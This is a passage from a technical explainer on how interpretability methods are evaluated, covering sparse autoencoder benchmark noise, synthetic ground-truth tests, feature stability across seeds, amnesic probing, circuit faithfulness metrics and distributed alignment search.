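- Auto-interpretability is the average score of 1,000 random latents.
- RAVEL is the causal editing test that the frozen-SAE study used. Its main score is the average of two parts, one for the intended change and one for how well other facts survive.
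- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether each concept has its own latents.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether removing a few latents can correct a biased classifier.

For TPP, the evaluator trains a probe for each of four professions, then finds the N latents whose removal most damages one probe, such as the "nurse" probe. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other three. If the nurse probe loses 12 percentage points and the others lose 3 on average, the score is 0.09.

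SCR starts with a probe that learns to recognise doctors from biased data, in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman. The probe can succeed by detecting gender. The evaluator sets to zero the N latents that differ most between men and women, then tests the probe on balanced data:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

The unbiased accuracy comes from a probe trained on balanced data. If the biased probe gets 70%, the unbiased one 90% and the repaired one 75%, SCR is 0.25. The usual setting for both TPP and SCR is N = 10, but SAEBench reports results for N from 2 to 500.

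### Five runs on one SAE

Chanin ran each test five times, with different evaluation seeds, on a published SAE with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Because the SAE never changed, all the variation in its scores was measurement error.

The size of this error determines how large a gap between two SAEs has to be before it means anything. If a single score has error variance σ², the difference between two independent scores has variance 2σ², and so a standard deviation of σ√2. Nobody knows σ exactly, so Chanin estimates it by s, the standard deviation of the five runs. Because five runs give only a rough estimate, the 95% threshold uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose cut-off is 2.776, and not the more familiar 1.96:

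minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For sparse probing with one latent, s is 0.009 and the minimum reliable difference is 0.035. If one SAE scores 0.74 and another 0.72 on single runs, the difference of 0.02 is too small to justify preferring the first.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
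| RAVEL, main score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

TPP's threshold is larger than its average score, so the score from a single run at the usual setting is mostly noise. Sae-probes is much steadier than ordinary sparse probing, probably because it averages over more than twenty times as many tasks.

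RAVEL's main score is much more stable than the two parts it averages. The parts have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but the average has one of only 0.001, so one part rises almost exactly as much as the other falls. This is probably because a stronger edit changes the intended fact more often but also disturbs more of the other facts. The average is reliable for comparing SAEs, but a researcher who cares only about changing the intended fact needs a gap of 0.075 between two SAEs to tell them apart.

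Averaging over several runs lowers the threshold. With S runs of each SAE, it becomes:

minimum reliable difference = t × s × √(2/S), with t taken at 2S − 2 degrees of freedom

This gives a threshold of 2.27s for three runs and 1.46s for five. Chanin's paper prints 1.6s and 1.0s, which omit a factor of √2. For one-latent sparse probing, the threshold falls to 0.020 with three runs and 0.013 with five, so five runs would be enough to confirm a gap of 0.02.

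Chanin repeated the test on three other SAEs, including one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama-3.1-8B, and found a broadly similar pattern, but the exact thresholds differed. With 500 latents removed, the standard deviation of SCR was 6% of its mean on the first SAE but 27% on the GPT-2 one.

### Telling SAEs apart during training

A score can be steady on one SAE but fail to distinguish it from others. Chanin therefore trained four very different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, each for 1.5 billion tokens, and scored them at 28 checkpoints. Two used BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens. The other two used Matryoshka training, which also makes the first part of the dictionary reconstruct activations on its own. Each pair had one SAE with 50 active latents and one with 100.

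Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, auto-interpretability and RAVEL's main score improved with training. TPP and SCR fell on all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents. SCR also fell on both BatchTopK SAEs at its usual setting of ten latents. The steeper of these two falls was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the run, which is three times SCR's minimum reliable difference.

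These declines are suspicious, but they don't prove that the metric is bad, because a falling score may reflect a real change in the SAE. Chanin treats them as clear signs of a bad metric, since they imply that training makes an SAE worse. But training rewards sparse reconstruction, and it could make an SAE worse at something else, such as keeping a concept within a few latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens and found that those trained on less data often did better on absorption, a fault in which a latent for words starting with S, for example, fails to activate on some of them because a more specific latent activates instead.

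To compare signal with noise, Chanin divided the spread of the four SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation between checkpoints, after removing the overall trend. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes and 1.8 for auto-interpretability. At a ratio near 1, choosing the better SAE from a single checkpoint is little more reliable than choosing at random.

Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike. For a harder test, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes they used at each training step. Each variant had three training seeds and nine usable checkpoints. This made it possible to split the variance of a score into three parts:

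variant share = V(variant) / [V(variant) + V(seed) + V(checkpoint)]

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL, main score | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
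| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

The variant share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand simulations with pure noise. Only seven of the 34 scores had a variant share above 0.20. Three of the seven are versions of reconstruction error, and a fourth is the share of latents that are ever active. Only the remaining three concern concepts: sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's main score.

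Even the RAVEL result is doubtful. The simulation gave every checkpoint independent noise, but checkpoints from one training run share starting weights. A standard test that allows for this compares the variant share with the training-seed share. For RAVEL, the ratio is about 3 × 0.25/0.26, or 2.9, and chance would produce a ratio at least that high about one time in ten. For both sae-probes scores, chance would produce a ratio at least as high as the observed one less than one time in a hundred.

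For one-latent sparse probing, 71% of the variance came from the training seed, so rerunning the evaluation would not help much, and a researcher would have to train more SAEs. The best variant on this score was also different for each of the three seeds. The same was true of eight other scores, but random picks would all differ 38% of the time, so the changing winners only illustrate the problem.

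These results come from one language model and one small change in design. Three seeds are the fewest that allow such a split, so the individual shares are rough. The four very different SAEs had only one seed each. Other scores might do better on variants that differ in other ways.

### An SAE test with 16,384 known features

For ground truth, Chanin used a synthetic data set from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*. It has 16,384 features, each a known direction in a space of 768 dimensions. A program generates every activation in four steps:

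1. It chooses which features are active. The most common is active 40% of the time and the rarest 0.05%, and some tend to occur together.
2. It enforces a hierarchy on 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't be active together.
3. It gives each active feature a random strength.
4. It multiplies each active direction by its strength, adds the results together and adds a constant vector.

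On average, about 34 features are active at once. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because a real language model probably has more features than any SAE can hold.

Two scores compare an SAE with these known features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether its latents point in the right directions. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity of the pairs:

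MCC = average of |wⱼ · dᵢ| over matched pairs

Here wⱼ is the direction of latent j and dᵢ is the direction of feature i, both of length 1. A perfect SAE scores 1. Random directions would score about 0.15, since each could match any of many features.

The F1 score measures whether latents are active at the right times. It compares each latent with its best-matching feature:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

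If a latent is active 100 times, 80 of them correctly, and its feature occurs 160 times, then precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A sparse probing task might be to detect whether a particular feature, or a combination of two or three, is active. As a negative control, Chanin ran tasks on the 12,288 rarest features, which the SAEs had little room to learn. A good quality score should rank the SAEs in the same order as MCC or F1 when the tasks use common features, but not when they use the rare ones. The table shows rank correlations across the 35 SAEs. Values between about −0.33 and 0.33 could easily be due to chance.

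| Score | With MCC | With F1 | With MCC, rare features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 | +0.01 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 | +0.19 |
| Sparse probing of combinations, 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 | +0.42 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | +0.60 | −0.49 | +0.71 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | +0.65 | +0.41 | – |
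| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 | – |

Sparse probing does well here, but it can't distinguish between the better SAEs. When probes used 16 latents to detect a single feature, almost every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing's good result on the negative control also depends on how rare the rare features are. When Chanin used a version of the data in which features were active 1.5 times as often, the correlation on rare features rose to 0.73.

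TPP fails at its usual setting and also fails the negative control. Its correlation of 0.60 with MCC when 500 latents are removed may arise only because TPP increases with the number of active latents. As an SAE uses more latents at once, MCC holds steady or rises slightly, whereas F1 falls for most designs, so any score that increases with the number of active latents will correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1, as TPP does. Karvonen and colleagues had already noticed that TPP scores are higher for SAEs with over 400 active latents, far more than researchers normally use.

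SCR looks acceptable with ten latents removed. However, Chanin also tested a perfect SAE, made from the 4,096 most common features and their exact activations, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect SAE represents the unwanted attribute with only one or two latents, so removing ten also removes several that the probe needs. SCR has no negative control, because the rare features almost never occur together. On three altered versions of the data, SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10. These correlations are imprecise because each version had only five SAEs, but they give no reason to trust SCR on a real model whose features are unknown.

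Auto-interpretability can't run on synthetic vectors, and neither can RAVEL, which needs a language model to edit. But Chanin tested all six scores on damaged versions of a real Gemma SAE. One version had a shuffled decoder, so each latent was still active at the same times but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction.

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
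| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, main score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Damaging the decoder didn't change the probing or auto-interpretability scores, because neither uses it. Sae-probes is the most reliable concept score in the audit, but an SAE could get a perfect score on it even with directions that were useless for steering. SCR and TPP detected the damage despite their faults.

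Reconstruction error is even more reliable than sae-probes, and it can favour the wrong SAE too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract what each one explains before choosing the next. These had the best reconstruction of any design but poor MCC and F1. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, reconstruction by these SAEs improved while their match with the true features got worse. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well but had the best F1, at about 0.88. (Plain logistic regression reached 0.974, so the features were there to find.)

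The synthetic data favours SAEs because every feature in it is a direction, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails on this data is unlikely to work on a language model. Success doesn't guarantee that a design will work on a language model, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how many features to include and how strongly to correlate them, and real models may have kinds of structure that nobody has thought to simulate.

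Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and running the other tests on more data sets, as sae-probes already does. This advice is not yet standard practice. Ghosh and colleagues, whose paper appeared about five months after the audit, still used the default SAEBench settings and included both scores. They found that several scores rose and fell irregularly as training data increased, and some of that irregularity may be the noise Chanin measured.

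### Different seeds, different features

Two SAEs can have the same score and still contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

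Shared latents had higher auto-interpretability scores on average, but some unshared ones also scored well, so a good description does not guarantee that a latent will reappear in another SAE. For example, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words.

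Later studies report higher figures. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) counted a feature as stable if it appeared in all three of its SAEs.

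| Study | Model | Latents | Active at once | Match required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | – | Encoder and decoder | 42% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 64 | Decoder | 75% average reappearance |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64 | Decoder | 64% stable |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 256 | Decoder | 3% stable |

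These percentages are not directly comparable, because the models, SAEs and counting rules differ. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three figures for this reason: the average similarity of each feature to its nearest counterpart, the share of features whose counterpart exceeds 0.7, and the share that pass Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. Overlap also depends heavily on the SAE's settings. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more active latents, and more after longer training. In the last row of the table, most latents were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

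A feature that fails to reappear is not necessarily noise. Suppose one SAE has latents along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has latents along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets cover the same three-dimensional space, but the highest similarity between a latent in one and a latent in the other is 2/3, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in real SAEs arises this way. The unstable features they studied covered similar regions of activation space across seeds. Some overlap would happen by chance, because these features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions. Better evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

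Removing unstable features also had much less effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. The unstable features' descriptions mostly concerned spelling, capital letters and punctuation.

Quality scores can level off long before the features stop changing. Ghosh and colleagues found that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the 500-million-token version on reconstruction and sparse probing, but only 2% of its features strictly matched, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens. A researcher who only needs good reconstruction could stop training early, but one who wants to publish a finding about a particular latent should first check that it reappears. For the same reason, an auditor who finds no latent for deception in one SAE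 can't conclude that the model has no such feature.

Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single one. They used six simple statistics, including how often a latent is active and how close its direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours. On SAEs with 64 active latents, the prediction had an area under the ROC curve of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activity alone. Closeness to neighbours was the best single predictor. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often than isolated ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected. A feature in a crowded region might match a neighbour of its true counterpart by accident, so they checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90, which makes accidental matches an unlikely explanation.

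A latent can also be inconsistent within one SAE. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a latent that was active on a passage stayed active on a paraphrase. In SAEs for GPT-2, this rate fell from 0.645 to 0.497 for rare latents as the number of latents allowed to be active rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. These SAEs keep only the highest-scoring latents, so a small change in wording can push one below the cut-off. Latents closest to the cut-off became inactive 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Training the SAE to keep the original latents ranked above their competitors on paraphrases raised the rate for rare latents by 8.8 percentage points. The rate should not reach 100%, because a latent for a particular word should become inactive when the paraphrase replaces that word.

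## Intervening on what is measured, and networks whose algorithm is known

Even if the Texas probe scored well on unfamiliar cities, passed its null tests and gave the same result on every run, Gemma might not use the information the probe detects. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes.

### Removing a property from the activations

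Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried this on BERT, a 2018 language model that learned by filling in masked words. They took six properties that probes can detect in BERT's final activations and removed them one at a time:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Delete the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

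They then passed the reduced activations to BERT's output layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word. Deleting directions can lower accuracy whatever the directions represent, so as a control they also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Words right after deletion (%) | Words right, random directions (%) |
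|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can identify where phrases start with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet deleting this information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, so the phrase result is the better evidence that a model can contain information it doesn't use.

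Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations, parts of speech and entity types all matter for predicting words. The evidence is weakest for grammatical relations, even though deleting them did the most damage. Deleting them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which leaves little information of any kind, and deleting 738 random dimensions was almost as harmful.

The answer also depends on the task. In the table, BERT could see the word that it had to predict. With the word masked, as in BERT's training, accuracy was about 57% before any deletion. Deleting phrase boundaries lowered it by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than random deletion did. Deleting grammatical relations lowered it exactly as much as deleting random directions, so the test gave no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations in this setting.

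### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

For circuits, the usual intervention is ablation, which replaces part of a model's activations with a neutral value. There are two opposite ways to use it:

- To test whether a circuit is necessary, ablate the circuit and leave everything else alone. The behaviour should disappear.
- To test whether it is sufficient, ablate everything else. The behaviour should survive.

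A circuit can pass a test of sufficiency but fail a test of necessity, for example when it contains only one of two attention heads that can each perform the whole task.

Researchers usually score sufficiency as faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use this version:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is the margin by which the model scores the right answer above a particular wrong one. The researcher measures m(circuit) after ablating everything outside the circuit, and m(nothing) after ablating everything in the model. If the full model's margin is 3.5, the circuit's is 3.0 and the fully ablated model's is −0.5, faithfulness is (3.0 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5), or 0.875.

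The best-studied example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues (2023) found in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the full model's margin. (Their formula leaves out m(nothing).)

Faithfulness scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A circuit that leaves out components which work against the right answer can favour that answer by a larger margin than the full model does. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. Neither circuit behaves much like the model it came from, so a higher score isn't always better.

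### The same circuit under different ablations

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the GPT-2 circuit fixed and rescored it after changing details of the test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components, not whole components | Substantially higher |
| Replace activations with those from another sentence, not with an average | Lower |
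| Ablate at every token, not only where the circuit's description calls for it | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the average | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Substantially higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular tokens, so ablating connections at those tokens is the closest test of their claim. The median score on that test was well over 100%.

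A small example shows the arithmetic behind the last row of the table. Suppose the full model has margins of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has margins of 3 and 1. The average margin is 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 89% of the model's average margin. But it recovers 75% of the margin on the first sentence and 200% on the second, and the average of those percentages is 138%. In the real data, a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's margin was close to zero. Much of the variation was less extreme but still large, so a good average can hide many sentences on which the circuit and the model behave differently.

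The choice of neutral value also affects what the circuit has to compute. Setting an activation to zero deletes everything in it, including information common to all the test sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next. Replacing it with an average over similar sentences deletes only what varies between them. A circuit tested with zeros therefore has to determine both that the answer is a name and which name it is, while a circuit tested with averages only has to determine which name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. If so, a score such as "87% faithful" describes a circuit together with a test, and two circuits can only be compared using the same test.

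### Components that compensate

Ablating a component isolates its contribution only if the rest of the model carries on as before, and often it doesn't. Hu and colleagues cite work by Rushing and Nanda (2024) showing that later components can partly make up for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies between inputs. Some of these later components are normally inactive. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to a margin of 3.5, and ablating it causes later heads to contribute an extra 1.5. The margin then falls by only 0.5, a quarter of the head's contribution on an ordinary run.

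Neuroscientists have met a similar difficulty. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but a permanent lesion in the same region causes only a temporary deficit. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, so it can exaggerate the region's own role. A measured effect therefore combines the component's contribution with the response of later components. Like redundancy, compensation makes a small effect hard to interpret unless the researcher has checked whether later components changed.

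### Copying one variable into another run

An ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it does. An interchange intervention tests the more specific claim that part of the network holds a particular variable of a particular algorithm. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical model that adds two-digit numbers as people do on paper, and so stores somewhere in its activations whether to carry a one.

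1. Run the model on 17 + 25. The units add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Run it on 30 + 47. The units add up to 7, so the carry is 0.
3. Run it on 17 + 25 again, but copy in the supposed carry features from the second run.
4. Make the same change in the pencil-and-paper algorithm. With a carry of 0, it gives 32.

If the model also answers 32, the result supports the claim. An answer of 77 would mean that the copied features contained the whole second sum, and an answer of 42 would mean that they had no effect. Repeating this on many pairs gives the interchange intervention accuracy:

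IIA = share of pairs on which the model and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap

The two sums in each pair need different carries. If both had a carry of 1, the algorithm would output 42 after the swap, and so would a model in which the copied features had no effect.

### When no single unit holds the variable

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show how a swap can fail even though the network follows the algorithm. Their small network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1:

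h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

answer "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The network gives the correct output for all four possible inputs. One hypothesis is that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. We can test this by running the network on (0, 1) with h₁ copied from a run on (1, 1). Under the hypothesis, both stored inputs are now 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false", which contradicts the hypothesis.

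The problem is that each unit mixes both inputs. The weights rotate the input vector by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden values back recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly. Swapping the first coordinate and then reapplying the 20-degree rotation gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, which sum to 1.88. The network then outputs "true", as the algorithm does.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so Geiger and colleagues learn it by gradient descent, adjusting it until swaps in the network have the effects the algorithm predicts. They call this distributed alignment search (DAS). They tried it on a network that decides whether (w = x) = (y = z), that is, whether "w = x" and "y = z" are both true or both false. DAS found directions for "w = x" and "y = z" with an IIA of 100%.

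IIA also reached 100% on a language task, for a variable recording whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But further analysis showed that the directions contained a separate representation of each word, and not the relation between them. The swap worked because copying both words' representations also copies the information that determines their relation. So IIA was perfect even though the description of what the network stores was wrong.

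IIA allows this because it compares only final answers. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the intermediate steps as well. After each step, the researcher translates the model's activations into the algorithm's terms and compares them with the algorithm's value at that point. Checking each step separately is not enough because errors can accumulate. If ten steps are each wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on as many as 20%. The researcher therefore also checks every chain of steps that starts at the input, and tests whether the model gives the same answer when the algorithm's values replace its own.

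### A patch that works through a dormant path

Searching for directions creates another risk, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate with a network of three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals the input, and the value travels through h₃. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant. It would affect the output if it were active, but it never is.

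To copy one direction v (of length 1) from a source run into a base run, a researcher changes the base activation as follows:

new activation = base + [v · source − v · base] v

A base input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant units, adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the direction stored x, although neither unit contributes to the output on any ordinary input. The two runs differ along this direction only because of the disconnected unit, but patching along it also activates the dormant unit, which changes the output.

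Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. They used DAS to search for a direction that stores which name comes first, once in an MLP that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little and once in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much of the model's margin each patch removed and how often it made the model choose the wrong name. If a patch removes more than 100% of the margin, the model favours the wrong name on average.

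| What the researchers patched | Margin removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying one direction of the MLP's activations removed nearly half the margin, but copying all of the MLP's activations, which include that direction, slightly helped the model. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore also eliminated most of its effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, so Makelov and colleagues regard it as a faithful representation.

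Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the disconnected-part test to the three-unit network's h₃, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part too, because an increase in h₃ can cancel a decrease in h₂. Without that part, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects a genuine direction.

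Their figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If the researcher first rescales it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5, but it is also 5 for the misleading direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of answers, whereas their own DAS studies often reach an IIA of around 85%. They would call a result of 4.2% a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that halving the margin matters even if the answer stays the same, because several components usually contribute to the answer and three shifts of that size together would change it.

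Part of the disagreement is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues are right that the direction reflects a real fact about the network's geometry. But the 46.7% is not evidence that this MLP normally passes on the order of the names, because patching the whole MLP shows no such effect. Comparing a patch on one direction with a patch on the entire component takes little compute and reveals this problem without the disputed test.

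### Any algorithm in any network

DAS allows only rotations and reflections, but the definition behind IIA doesn't require this. The directions could come from any reversible function of the activations, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any such function is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, with perfect IIA. The theorem has five assumptions:

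- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary.

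The second and third assumptions matter most. Because each activation identifies its input, a complicated enough function can recover everything about both runs. It can then produce an activation that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires, so in effect the function carries out the algorithm and the network only outputs the result.

The theorem proves that such a function exists, but not that it can be learned from data. The experiments therefore use a trainable, reversible neural network in place of the rotation. On the equality task, this non-linear map reached an IIA of over 80% for a network with random weights. On a trained network, rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in the first, but this difference vanished with the non-linear map. The rotation results alone might suggest that the variables are mostly in the early layers.

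The second task again used the sentences with two names. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. The non-linear map reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. On the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only begins to learn the task at about step 3,000. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but in practice the map also reached high IIA on networks that didn't.

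Restricting the map to linear functions removes this freedom, because a rotation can't look up an input and compute an answer. Linear IIA on the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly as the model learned the task, as a useful measure should. This is a practical reason to prefer linear maps.

Unrestricted maps will find structure anywhere, but a linear map may miss a variable that a network stores in a non-linear form, and there is evidence that some networks store variables this way. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more believable but admit that they can't formally justify the preference. Linear maps can also mislead, since their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. The same problem arose with probes, where a more powerful classifier can learn the task by itself, and control tasks were one response.

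Two checks reduce this problem. The first is to repeat the search on a network with random weights and report both scores. The second is to test on new data. The non-linear map's IIA was low when the test sentences contained names it had not seen in training. Linear searches also need this second check. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, describe a researcher who accepts a change as the intended intervention only if the result matches the prediction, so no experiment could refute the researcher's theory. DAS comes close to doing the same on its training pairs because it adjusts the rotation until the predictions come true. Only pairs outside the training data can therefore provide evidence against the proposed algorithm.

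### Compiling a program into a transformer

Disputes like the one over GPT-2's MLP are hard to settle because nobody knows GPT-2's algorithm. Researchers have therefore built transformers that run algorithms they chose. These transformers provide a kind of ground truth that synthetic activations lack, because they perform a whole computation and researchers can intervene on each step.

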